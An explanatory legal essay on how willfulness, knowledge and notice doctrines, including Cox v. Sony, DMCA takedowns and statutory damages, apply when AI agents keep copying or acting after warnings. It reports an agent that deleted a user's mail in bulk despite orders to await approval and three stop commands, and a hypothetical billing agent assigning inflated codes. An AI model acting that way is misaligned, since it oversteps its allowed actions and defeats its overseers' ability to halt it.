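# Willfulness and notice when an AI agent keeps acting after a warning

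## What courts mean by intent, knowledge and notice, and how an AI agent acts

Many statutes use "willful" to describe the more blameworthy ways of breaking a rule. Willfulness usually raises the penalty, and some offenses require it. Courts have more or less settled what such words mean for people and for companies that act through people, but the words fit AI agents less well. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as browsing, buying or running code, towards a goal. After a warning that it is copying protected work or entering a computer system without permission, an agent may carry on for days even though no person decided that it should.

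Several parties can be involved when an agent acts. The developer is the company that builds the agent and usually runs the underlying model. The deployer is the business or person that puts it to work for its own purposes, and the user is whoever gives it a particular task. The deployer and user can be the same person, as in a small accident in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had tried out an agent on a test inbox for weeks before using it on the real one. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own computer. Yue told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, but it began deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot of the chat, in which Yue orders the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while the commands keep running. Yue had to run to the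 computer. If the mailbox had belonged to a customer who sent those same messages, there would have been a harm and three clear warnings, but nobody would have intended the harm.

A law-firm article on the legal-news site Mondaq describes a hypothetical struggling hospital whose AI billing agent has orders to maximize receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning inflated billing codes. Health care fraud requires that someone acted "knowingly and willfully", and on these facts no human did. The staff were at worst negligent in failing to catch the errors. But the hypothetical doesn't include a warning. If an auditor had written to the hospital about the codes, someone there might have known about them, and the question of whether a human acted knowingly and willfully would have to be reconsidered.

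The law also does not always require that a person choose the final harmful act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway of their apartment building. Knoller did not order the attack, but she had kept walking the dogs unmuzzled through the building after about 30 earlier incidents and advice to muzzle and train them. For the murder charge, the state's supreme court asked whether she was aware that she was endangering someone's life. The comparison with software is limited because Knoller was there with the dogs, while a deployer may be asleep when its agent is working.

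### The scale of mental states

The intent, knowledge or recklessness that a law requires is a "mental state", which lawyers call *mens rea* or *scienter*. The usual American starting point is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, which many states have drawn on. It sets out four grades of mental state. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case about sentences for gun possession, four justices described the same grades and illustrated them with examples from driving.

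A person acts purposely when causing the result is their conscious object. The example in the opinion on FindLaw is a driver who steers straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him. A person acts knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going knows he will hit the pedestrian, even though he would prefer an empty road.

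Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. Speeding through a crowded area can qualify even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half. Negligence involves the same kind of risk and an equally gross departure, except that the person fails to perceive a risk they should have perceived. Think of someone who reverses out of a driveway beside a playground and never once looks back. On this scale awareness separates the two lower grades, and awareness is just what a warning can supply. (Some civil courts will also accept a risk so obvious that the defendant should have known of it.)

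Two of the Code's rules matter for agents. First, when a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough to convict. Second, the required mental state applies separately to each material element of an offense. A deployer may know that its agent copies photographs, because that is the agent's job, but not know that the owner has refused permission. A court therefore has to ask what the deployer knew about each element. Most warnings bear only on whether the deployer knew it lacked permission.

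### Willfulness, and liability without fault

The mental state that "willfully" requires varies by statute. Under the Code, acting knowingly is enough unless the statute indicates that more is required, and many statutes do require more. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully*, a note for federal judges in the western states who instruct criminal juries, lists the variations instead of giving a general definition. A person can willfully sell unregistered securities without knowing that the sale is unlawful, but willfully failing to pay over payroll taxes means voluntarily and intentionally violating a known legal duty. Criminal copyright law also requires the defendant to have known that the act was illegal, according to Just Security.

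Civil law usually defines willfulness more broadly than criminal law does. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which arose because insurers had not told customers that credit reports had affected their premiums. The Court rejected the insurers' argument that only a knowing failure is "willful", and held that where willfulness is a condition of civil liability, it generally covers reckless violations as well. Under the credit-reporting statute, a consumer can recover only actual losses for a negligent violation. For a willful one, the consumer can recover $100 to $1,000 even without proof of loss, and can also be awarded punitive damages. A court could therefore find a deployer "willful" in a civil suit on evidence that would not support a criminal conviction under a statute that uses the same word.

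Some liability requires no mental state. The Code allows this for minor offenses that it classes as "violations", and for offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. For example, a driver with an expired parking meter is fined whether or not they noticed the time. Mondaq's article gives a harsher example, the rule that holds corporate officers liable for certain misdemeanors under federal food and drug law, and suggests that legislatures might extend it to companies' use of AI agents. Civil copyright infringement in the United States also requires no mental state. An owner can win against a copier who meant no harm and didn't know the work was protected, though the size of the award can depend on what the copier knew. So even if a warning to an agent that copies doesn't affect whether the deployer is liable, it may greatly affect how much the deployer pays.

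### Actual and constructive notice

Notice is information that a court treats as having reached a party. It is actual if the party received it, and constructive if the party should have had it. The Uniform Commercial Code, the body of model rules that American states have enacted for sales and other business dealings, draws the lines with unusual care. Under the Maine Legislature's *§1-1202. Notice; knowledge*, a person has notice of a fact in any of these cases:

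- they actually know it;
- they have received a notification of it;
- the facts they do know give them reason to know it.

"Knowledge" means only actual knowledge. A person "receives" a notification when it comes to their attention, or when someone duly delivers it, in a reasonable form, to a place the recipient has held out as the one for such messages. An unopened email can therefore give notice without giving knowledge, so it does not by itself satisfy a statute that requires knowledge.

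Under the section, notice to an organization takes effect when it reaches the individual conducting the transaction, or when it would have reached that individual had the organization used due diligence, if that is earlier. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably complying with them. The rule governs commercial transactions, so in a copyright case it can serve only as an analogy. The analogy is imperfect because the rule assumes that an individual conducts the transaction, and when an AI agent does the work there may be no such individual. The part about routines fits better, since a court could ask whether the deployer had any reliable way to get an objection from the front office to whoever could switch the agent off.

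The content of a warning also matters, because a general alert that some customers are criminals is weaker evidence than a demand to stop a particular activity. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offenses for shipping on behalf of illegal online pharmacies, and alleged that two agencies and Congress had repeatedly put the company on notice. Four days into the trial they dropped the case. According to Just Security, the judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who spoke with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The prosecutors gave no reason for dropping the case, so it is hard to be sure why it failed.

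### The working loop, and where a warning drops out of it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent repeats as it works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a text called the prompt, which contains the system prompt (standing written instructions that come before any task), a list of the available tools and the user's task. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final answer or a tool call, a request to do something such as open a web page or run a command. If the model produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call, and a single task can involve hundreds of rounds. The harness can write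 each event to a log, which is the stored record of what the agent received and did.

"The agent read the warning" therefore means, fairly exactly, that the words of the warning were in the text the model received before it produced its next step. They can come from a user's message, a revised system prompt, or a web page the agent has opened.

How a warning reaches an AI agent affects how much weight it carries. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" that gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each a level of authority. A stranger's web page has no such authority. The first version of the rules, from 2024, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the model to treat instructions inside tool results "as information rather than instructions". This makes sense, because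 otherwise any page could hijack any agent that opened it. But it also means that an owner's "do not copy these pictures" reaches the model as a fact about the page, not as an order. A well-made agent should still take account of that fact, but the owner cannot count on the agent to do so.

An agent can also lose a warning after receiving it. A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. When Codex nears this limit, it compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Yue blamed compaction for the deleted mail. The real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. That explains why the deletions began, but not why three later orders to stop had no effect, and Yue's posts leave that question open.

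An agent's log can still contain a warning that is no longer in the model's prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which covers the company's hosted agent service, describes the log as a durable record of everything that happened, kept outside the model's context window. The harness can fetch old events from the log, but nothing guarantees that it will fetch the relevant one. A lawyer who finds the owner's objection in the log has shown that it reached the agent at some point, but needs further proof that it was still in the prompt when the agent made its five-hundredth copy.

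An agent can also lose a warning when a new session starts. Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat, says each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". That holds unless someone has built a way to carry notes across. Information can also be lost between agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's system as it stood in 2025. A lead agent started three to five subagents at a time, each with its own context window, and they returned only condensed findings. The subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them while they ran. If one subagent opened a page with an objection on it and left the objection out of its summary, the other agents would continue without that information.

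Other warnings never reach the agent. They go to people by email or post, and stay in an inbox that nobody has connected to the agent or to the staff who supervise it.

### The photograph example

In a hypothetical case that combines these concepts, a deployer's agent copies 40 photographs a day for 20 days, 800 in all. The owner has registered each photograph separately. The copying infringes the owner's copyright, and only the mental state is in dispute. The owner's objection appears in four places.

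| Day | Where the objection arrives | Copies made on later days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On a web page that the agent reads | 760 |
| 3 | In an email to the deployer's general inbox | 680 |
| 10 | In a letter to the developer | 400 |
| 14 | In an alert that an employee of the deployer dismisses | 240 |

On day 1 the objection is in the agent's prompt, and perhaps in a log that the deployer could search, but no person has seen it. The email on day 3 goes to an address that the deployer holds out to the public, so by analogy with the commercial rule the deployer has probably received it, even if nobody has read it. The letter on day 10 goes to a different company, the developer, which may be able to cut the agent off but may not know which of its customers is doing the copying. Day 14 is the first time there is proof that the objection was put in front of a person at the deployer. The click on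 "dismiss" proves that an alert was on the screen, but it is weaker evidence that anyone read it.

The order of events is also a problem for a prosecutor, because the deployer's last deliberate act may have been to start the agent on day 1, before any employee could have known of an objection. The deployer did nothing after the email and the alert. The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and it allows liability for a failure to act alone only where the offense expressly covers omissions or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor who relied on the alert would have to establish a legal duty to stop the agent, or persuade the court that the copying on days 15 to 20 was still the deployer's own conduct.

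## What a warning changes in patent, copyright and content-removal law

In the photograph example the deployer is liable from its agent's first copy, so the objections can only raise what it owes. If the owner sued the developer instead, for helping the deployer to infringe, the letter of day 10 would matter for another reason, since some kinds of liability for someone else's wrong depend on knowledge. And if someone had posted the photographs on a public website, a notice in the right form would have put the site under pressure to take them down quickly. A letter can have one of these effects without the others. (A letter that withdraws permission to enter a computer system can do something else again, which is to make later access unlawful.)

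### Higher awards against a direct infringer

A company that uses a patented method without permission owes damages for direct infringement even if nobody there had heard of the patent, and an agent could infringe simply by carrying out the method's steps. The infringer's mental state matters when a judge decides whether to increase the damages, which section 284 of the Patent Act allows up to three times the amount found.

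In the leading case, *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court held that culpability generally depends on what the infringer knew when it acted. In 2002 Halo sent Pulse, another supplier of electronic components, something like a warning: two letters offering to license its patents. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling. A jury later found it highly probable that Pulse had infringed willfully, but the trial judge refused to increase the damages because Pulse had presented a reasonable defense in court. The Supreme Court rejected the test then in use, under which such a defense was enough even if the company hadn't thought of it when it infringed.

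For an agent that keeps running, the date of the deployer's response is therefore as important as the date of the warning. An engineer's memo from the week the letter arrived is good evidence of what the deployer believed while its agent worked, and much stronger than an expert report commissioned for the trial two years later. Knowledge doesn't oblige the judge to increase damages, however. The Court meant higher awards for egregious cases and left judges free to refuse them even then.

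Many patent owners sue without first sending a letter. Federal trial judges disagree on whether the complaint itself counts as notice of the patent. In *ZapFraud v. Barracuda Networks* (2021), Judge Colm Connolly in Delaware ruled that it does not, reasoning that a complaint is meant to obtain relief for an existing claim, not to create a new one. In *BillJCo v. Apple* (2022), Judge Alan Albright in Texas accepted that a complaint can establish the defendant's knowledge of the patent for its later conduct.

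Albright's view seems to fit an agent better. A patent suit can last for years, and a deployer whose agent runs the patented method every few minutes during that time knows about the patent, whether it learned of it from a letter or from the complaint. The practical objection is that few defendants shut down a product on the day they are sued, so if a complaint is enough, nearly every patent suit will soon contain a claim of willfulness. A patent owner can avoid this dispute by sending a letter before suing.

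The Ninth Circuit's *17.37 Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, a note for judges instructing civil juries, explains that at any time before final judgment, a copyright owner may choose statutory damages instead of actual losses and the infringer's profits. An owner who registered the work too late generally loses that choice. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets the ranges within which the court can award statutory damages.

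| What the court finds | Statutory damages for each work |
|---|---|
| The infringer neither knew nor had reason to know it was infringing | Can go as low as $200 |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 |
| Willful infringement | Up to $150,000 |

Statutory damages for copyright infringement are counted per work, so a deployer is exposed to one award if its agent copies one photograph 500 times, and to 500 awards if the agent copies 500 separately registered photographs.

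A deployer may not qualify for the lowest damages figure if its agent copied from a source with a proper copyright notice. Under section 401 of the Copyright Act, a defendant who had access to a published copy bearing such a notice ordinarily can't reduce the damages by claiming that the infringement was innocent. The rule depends on access, so the owner need not prove that a person read the notice. A deployer could still argue that a web page isn't a "published copy" under the statute.

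A copyright owner seeking the highest damages must show that the defendant knew its acts infringed, or acted with reckless disregard for the owner's rights or willful blindness to them. The Ninth Circuit's *17.39 Copyright—Damages—Willful Infringement* sets out this test, and its commentary shows that a warning alone doesn't establish willfulness. In one case, the court upheld a finding of willfulness against a defendant who ignored the revocation of its license and kept using the work. In another, it held that continuing after notice isn't willful if the defendant reasonably and in good faith believes it is not infringing. The court also found too little evidence of willfulness where the real-estate site Zillow responded appropriately to a complaint about photographs but couldn't get the owner to supply proof of ownership.

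A deployer that pauses its agent, asks the owner for proof and resumes only after a sensible answer is in roughly Zillow's position. The position of a deployer that never read the warning letter is less clear. It can hardly claim a good-faith belief that the copying was lawful, because nobody there had formed a belief about it. But the owner must prove willfulness, and the Ninth Circuit also notes that negligence is not enough.

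According to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the studios suing Midjourney, which runs an AI image generator, plead that the company itself makes infringing copies and that the infringement is willful because it ignored their letters. Proving willfulness may also help a copyright owner who claims the infringer's profits instead of statutory damages, since the Ninth Circuit has let non-willful infringers deduct income taxes and management fees from the profits they must hand over.

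### *Cox* and knowledge of someone else's infringement

Copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability, which is liability for someone else's infringement. A vicarious infringer profits from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. A contributory infringer helps in some more culpable way, and until 2026 a warning could do much to prove contributory infringement. Law professor Tyler Ochoa traces the usual test to a 1971 appeals court decision (*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). Under that test, a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. A copyright owner could therefore give the defendant that knowledge by sending a letter, then cite the defendant's continued service as the contribution.

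The record companies built their case against Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, on that formula. They hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software detected illegal file sharing and traced it to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. By Cox's account, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the company warned a subscriber after the second notice. After later notices, it suspended service until the subscriber responded, and after further notices, until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices, Cox might end the service.

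Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in the period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also had messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable, found the infringement willful, and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $99,800 each. Without the willfulness finding, the maximum would have been $30,000 a work, or about $300 million, so roughly $700 million of the award depended on it.

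The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious verdict and the damages but upheld contributory liability. It reasoned that supplying a product to someone the supplier knows will use it to infringe is culpable enough. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe and doing too little to stop them isn't enough.

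Both routes come from older cases about copying technology. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable for selling the Betamax video recorder. The Court refused because people could record a program to watch later without infringing copyright. A product or service counts as tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

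*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) supplies the other route. Two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people mostly used to infringe copyright. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence of the companies' intent: they sought former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that courts had effectively shut down; they built no filters; and their advertising income grew with use of the software. Ochoa points out that the missing filters would not have been enough alone. After *Cox*, the same is probably true of ignored warnings, which can support other evidence that a company wanted infringement but can't replace it.

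Cox had advertised nothing of the kind, and internet access plainly has lawful uses. The Court also noted that Cox had discouraged infringement, however grudgingly, through its warnings and suspensions. The result brings copyright close to patent law, where Congress wrote the same two routes into the statute. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) draws the same parallel. In patent law, inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, though willful blindness also suffices under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A letter can supply that knowledge, but the patent owner must still prove that the defendant actively encouraged the infringement.

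Trademark law has so far kept the stricter rule. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that this rule closely resembles the one the Court had just rejected for copyright, and expects defendants to attack it. For now, a warning that an agent's customer is selling counterfeit handbags may expose the developer to more legal risk than a warning that the customer is copying photographs of handbags.

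Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. Under that general law, a person is liable for helping a wrongdoer with the intent that the wrong succeed. Courts can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, and a court could find that they intended to help even if they wanted nobody hurt.

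Under this approach, the record companies lost because each notice identified a connection but not who had used it to infringe. After three notices about a family home, Cox might be nearly certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it couldn't tell whether that would be a parent, a child or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. It could tell even less when the connection belonged to a university, a hospital or a smaller internet company that bought its access from Cox. Sotomayor concluded that Cox was at most indifferent, which does not amount to intent.

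An agent's developer may know much more than an internet provider does. Its logs can connect the copying to a named account, a written task and a list of files. If an owner's letter identified the task, and the developer could see that the agent would continue it, Sotomayor's reasoning might support liability. But lower courts must follow the majority. Sotomayor objected that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who announced that his last provider had cut him off because of years of piracy.

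The Court did not decide the second question Cox presented, which was whether mere knowledge of another's direct infringement is enough for willfulness under section 504(c). Ochoa observes that the question got little attention at the hearing and that the opinion does not directly address it. Because the Court found that Cox was not liable as a contributory infringer, it did not need to decide whether Cox's contribution had been willful. Ochoa infers that mere knowledge won't make a contributory infringer willful either. This seems sound but remains an inference, and it concerns only those who contribute to someone else's infringement, so it doesn't help a deployer that a court treats as the direct infringer.

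### How far *Cox* protects an agent's developer

Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that in 2025 a judge let music publishers pursue secondary claims on allegations that Anthropic knowingly allowed its model Claude to reproduce song lyrics and benefited financially. After *Cox*, alleging knowledge does less to support such a claim, and AI companies have used the decision successfully. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Times dropped its contributory claim after OpenAI filed a motion relying on *Cox*.

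The argument for protecting developers is that a general-purpose agent can book travel, fix code and fill in forms, so it has at least as many lawful uses as a video recorder. Arnold & Porter argues in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) that a provider of such a tool should not be contributorily liable merely because some users infringe with it, provided that the company doesn't market, design or otherwise steer it towards infringement. On that view, a developer that receives an owner's letter on day 10 and does nothing is still not contributorily liable.

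But an internet provider and an agent's developer do very different things. The Court described internet companies as having limited knowledge of how people use their services and no direct control over that use. Sony had no further dealings with customers after selling them a recorder. Ochoa faults the majority for overlooking the difference between selling a product and providing a continuing service. An agent is an extreme case of a continuing service. The developer of a fully hosted agent runs the whole working loop and could stop the copying between one photograph and the next.

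On a literal reading of *Cox*, that difference doesn't matter for contributory liability, because the majority allowed only two ways of proving intent and control is neither of them. Control does matter for other claims. An owner may argue that the developer makes the copies itself, which would make it a direct infringer, and *Cox* wouldn't apply. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, disputes a version of this argument, maintaining that it can't be liable for the automated responses its "answer engine" gives to users' prompts. An owner may also use the developer's control to argue for vicarious liability.

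Lower courts have begun to find gaps in the protection as well. Their early rulings mostly decide motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could amount to a valid claim. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, but the claim targeted particular scripts within it that allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge allowed the claim because those scripts plausibly had no lawful use.

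If other courts examine software part by part in this way, agent developers have reason to worry. An agent usually comes with a set of tools and may accept add-ons for special jobs. The agent as a whole would easily pass the *Sony* test, but an add-on whose only function is to strip watermarks from stock photographs before saving them might not.

*Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026) tested both when automated copying can be attributed to a company and the limits of *Cox*. Film companies alleged that internet addresses connected with Meta had downloaded at least 2,396 of their adult films, 6,008 times in all, through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Meta suggested that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded them for personal use. But the addresses had downloaded children's cartoons and pornography on the same day when the titles shared a keyword,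 and had downloaded episodes of a television series out of order. Judge Eumi Lee thought it reasonable to infer that Meta had run an algorithm for a business purpose, and allowed the direct infringement claim to proceed.

The films' owners had also claimed, in the alternative, that Meta contributed to infringement by its employees. Lee held that providing servers, accounts and internet addresses would not be enough under *Cox*, but that setting up an algorithm and private cloud servers to download through BitTorrent was different because these were active steps to encourage the copying. Lee also called them tools tailored to infringement. An appeals court may reject that description, since private cloud servers have many lawful uses, but the ruling rests on inducement and doesn't depend on it. The owners didn't need a warning either, because Lee found that in adequately alleging that Meta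 ordered the use of BitTorrent, they had also alleged actual knowledge. Lee did not reach the question of notice.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sent MiniMax, a Chinese company whose service Hailuo AI makes images and short videos, a letter documenting the infringement and demanding that it stop. The service continued. But Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the contributory claim in the studios' suit survived because the company's advertising had featured their characters. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes Judge Stanley Blumenfeld's finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". The same studios have argued in the Midjourney case that *Cox* leaves claims of intentional promotion intact, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner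 Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

One ruling does give decisive weight to ignored warnings. Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company, alleged that Twitter did nothing about more than 100 takedown notices it had sent. Six days after the *Cox* decision, a federal judge in California let all three of the company's copyright theories proceed. In a footnote, the judge distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit provisionally concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringement.

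That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. The majority held that contributory liability can't rest only on knowledge and insufficient action, and doing nothing is a form of insufficient action. The Ninth Circuit's *17.21 Secondary Liability—Contributory Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof*, which guides trial judges in California, now quotes *Cox* for the point that knowledge alone is not enough to make a service provider liable. Still, a developer would be unwise to depend on winning that argument. Even a half-hearted system of warnings and suspensions helped Cox, and Twitter allegedly had no comparable response to those notices.

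### Vicarious liability as the remaining route

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, which requires neither intent nor knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *17.20 Secondary Liability—Vicarious Infringement—Elements and Burden of Proof* requires the owner to prove that the defendant benefited financially and directly from someone else's infringement and had the right and ability to supervise or control it. An optional third element is that the defendant failed to exercise that right and ability. Control means having both the legal right and the practical ability to stop the infringement.

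A recent dispute over film technology shows that a company can owe damages under this rule for infringement it may not have noticed. Disney hired a visual-effects company, Digital Domain, to work on its 2017 film *Beauty and the Beast*. Digital Domain captured the actors' faces with software called MOVA, which turned out to belong to another firm, Rearden. The trial judge dismissed the contributory claim because Rearden had no evidence that Disney knew of the infringement. The vicarious claim went to a jury, which found Disney liable and awarded $250,638 in actual damages. The judge set that verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Koh.

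Disney's contract gave it weekly progress reports, the right to review work in progress and the right to terminate for copyright infringement. Its director and effects supervisor both attended every capture session. Disney objected that it had over 200 vendors on the film and couldn't check all their software. But it used only four effects companies, paid Digital Domain $31 million, and could have made the same inquiries about MOVA that other studios had made. A month before the contract, a trade newspaper had reported that Rearden's founder claimed Digital Domain had no license.

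The evidence closest to an agent's unread warning was a Rearden copyright notice that appeared on the computers at the film set each time someone loaded a new data file. The director and the supervisor testified that they never saw it. Koh held that the jury was free to disbelieve them, and that the claim didn't depend on their having seen the notice, because they could have seen it had they diligently used their rights to review the work. A court that took the same approach to an agent's log would care less about whether an employee had opened it than about whether the company had the right and the practical means to read it.

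*Rearden* has a limited reach. The court left open whether a copyright owner must always prove that the defendant could identify the infringement, because it found enough evidence of that ability. In earlier decisions, the same court had protected companies that would have had to search huge quantities of material. Google could not compare every image on the internet with every copyrighted one, and Zillow could not pick out the infringing photographs among its users' uploads. Napster had a weaker defense because it could search an index of song titles. Under *Rearden*, a company need only have been able to recognize the conduct as potentially infringing, so an unresolved dispute over ownership is no excuse.

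A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks a day would compare itself to Google and Zillow. A warning can matter to such a developer even though knowledge isn't an element of the claim, because without one it might have to search every user's tasks for infringement. If a letter names the account, the website and the files, the developer can look up the relevant tasks, as long as it keeps logs and can read them. A developer whose software runs on the user's own computer with someone else's model may be unable to act on the letter, because it never sees the task and can't stop it.

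Financial benefit is the harder element of vicarious liability for copyright owners to prove. The Fourth Circuit found Cox not vicariously liable because the record companies had not proved it, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. Subscribers paid a flat monthly fee and would have paid it even if they all stopped infringing. The record companies showed that customers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees for using more data, but not that anyone had paid more to infringe. Ochoa thinks Cox would probably have been liable if they had proved financial benefit, since most courts treat the power to end a customer's access as sufficient control.

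An agent sold by flat subscription closely resembles Cox's service. Charging by use ties the fee more closely to infringement, since every copied photograph adds to the bill, but the Fourth Circuit's treatment of the heavy data users suggests that higher bills alone may not be enough. The copyright owner would have a stronger case by showing that the ability to infringe attracts customers. In *Strike 3*, the Northern District of California accepted a version of that theory for training data: better films make better AI models, which attract users, so Meta could foresee a financial gain from the copying. The judge rejected the simpler argument that Meta benefited by not paying for licenses, because the Ninth Circuit does not treat saved license fees as a direct benefit.

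Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, a post on a music-business blog, reports that publishers withdrew a vicarious liability claim over Claude and attributes the decision to *Cox*. If that is the reason, the publishers were being cautious, since the Court did not rule on vicarious liability. Ochoa believes an honest reading of *Cox* should make courts wary of using the doctrine against internet access providers, but the argument is weaker for a company that chooses the steps.

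Vicarious liability could also reach a deployer. If a court decided that the developer made the copies, a deployer that set the task, received the results and could cancel the contract would resemble Disney in its dealings with its effects company, Digital Domain. Disney's contract gave it some protection, because Digital Domain promised to cover its losses from infringement. A company that is vicariously liable but didn't know of the infringement should at least avoid the highest statutory damages, which still require knowledge, recklessness or willful blindness. Once the company has received a warning, it is much harder to argue that it lacked all three.

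### Notices that call for removal

Some warnings have a more automatic effect under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA. Its section 512 shields certain online services from damages if they meet its conditions. To keep this protection, a site that hosts users' material must act "expeditiously" to remove or block material when it receives a valid notice or learns of specific infringement in some other way. The law sets no fixed deadline. A site that acts too slowly loses the protection but isn't automatically liable, because the copyright owner must still prove infringement under the ordinary rules.

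Internet access providers such as Cox have no takedown duty because they don't host the material, but they too need a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The shield does not require a service to monitor its users. A host cannot use the shield if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Ochoa explains that courts require more control than the power to delete a file, since otherwise every host able to obey a takedown notice would count as having control.

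Form matters more for a DMCA takedown notice than for other warnings. The owner must identify the work and the material to be removed, provide contact details, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and sign. A notice that falls well short of these requirements generally doesn't count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. The same notice could still help show willfulness by a deployer whose agent was doing the copying, because the ordinary test of willfulness doesn't require a warning to take any particular form. An email that reads "your bot is stealing my photographs" may fail as a DMCA notice and yet be enough to make continued copying reckless.

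Section 512 fits AI agents badly. It protects companies that merely transmit data only if they don't select the material, but much of an agent's work is selecting material. It protects hosts for material stored "at the direction of a user". Suppose a user asks for pictures of lighthouses, and the agent chooses 40 copyrighted photographs and saves them in the developer's cloud storage. The developer would argue that the user directed the storage by setting the task. The copyright owner would reply that the developer's model, not the user, chose the pictures.

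It is debatable whether services still need the shield. Sotomayor wrote that *Cox* makes it obsolete, since an internet provider that faces no liability for known infringers has no reason to qualify for it. Ochoa thinks hosts should keep following the takedown rules, because they can be directly or vicariously liable without intent. Ochoa's advice seems safer for a developer that stores what its agents collect.

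Some notices have no such effect even when a machine reads them correctly. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but the file doesn't block them. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled, in the combined litigation against OpenAI, that ignoring that file when crawling a site doesn't violate the DMCA's separate ban on circumventing access controls, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). A site's owner could still offer the file as evidence that the company running the crawler knew it lacked permission.

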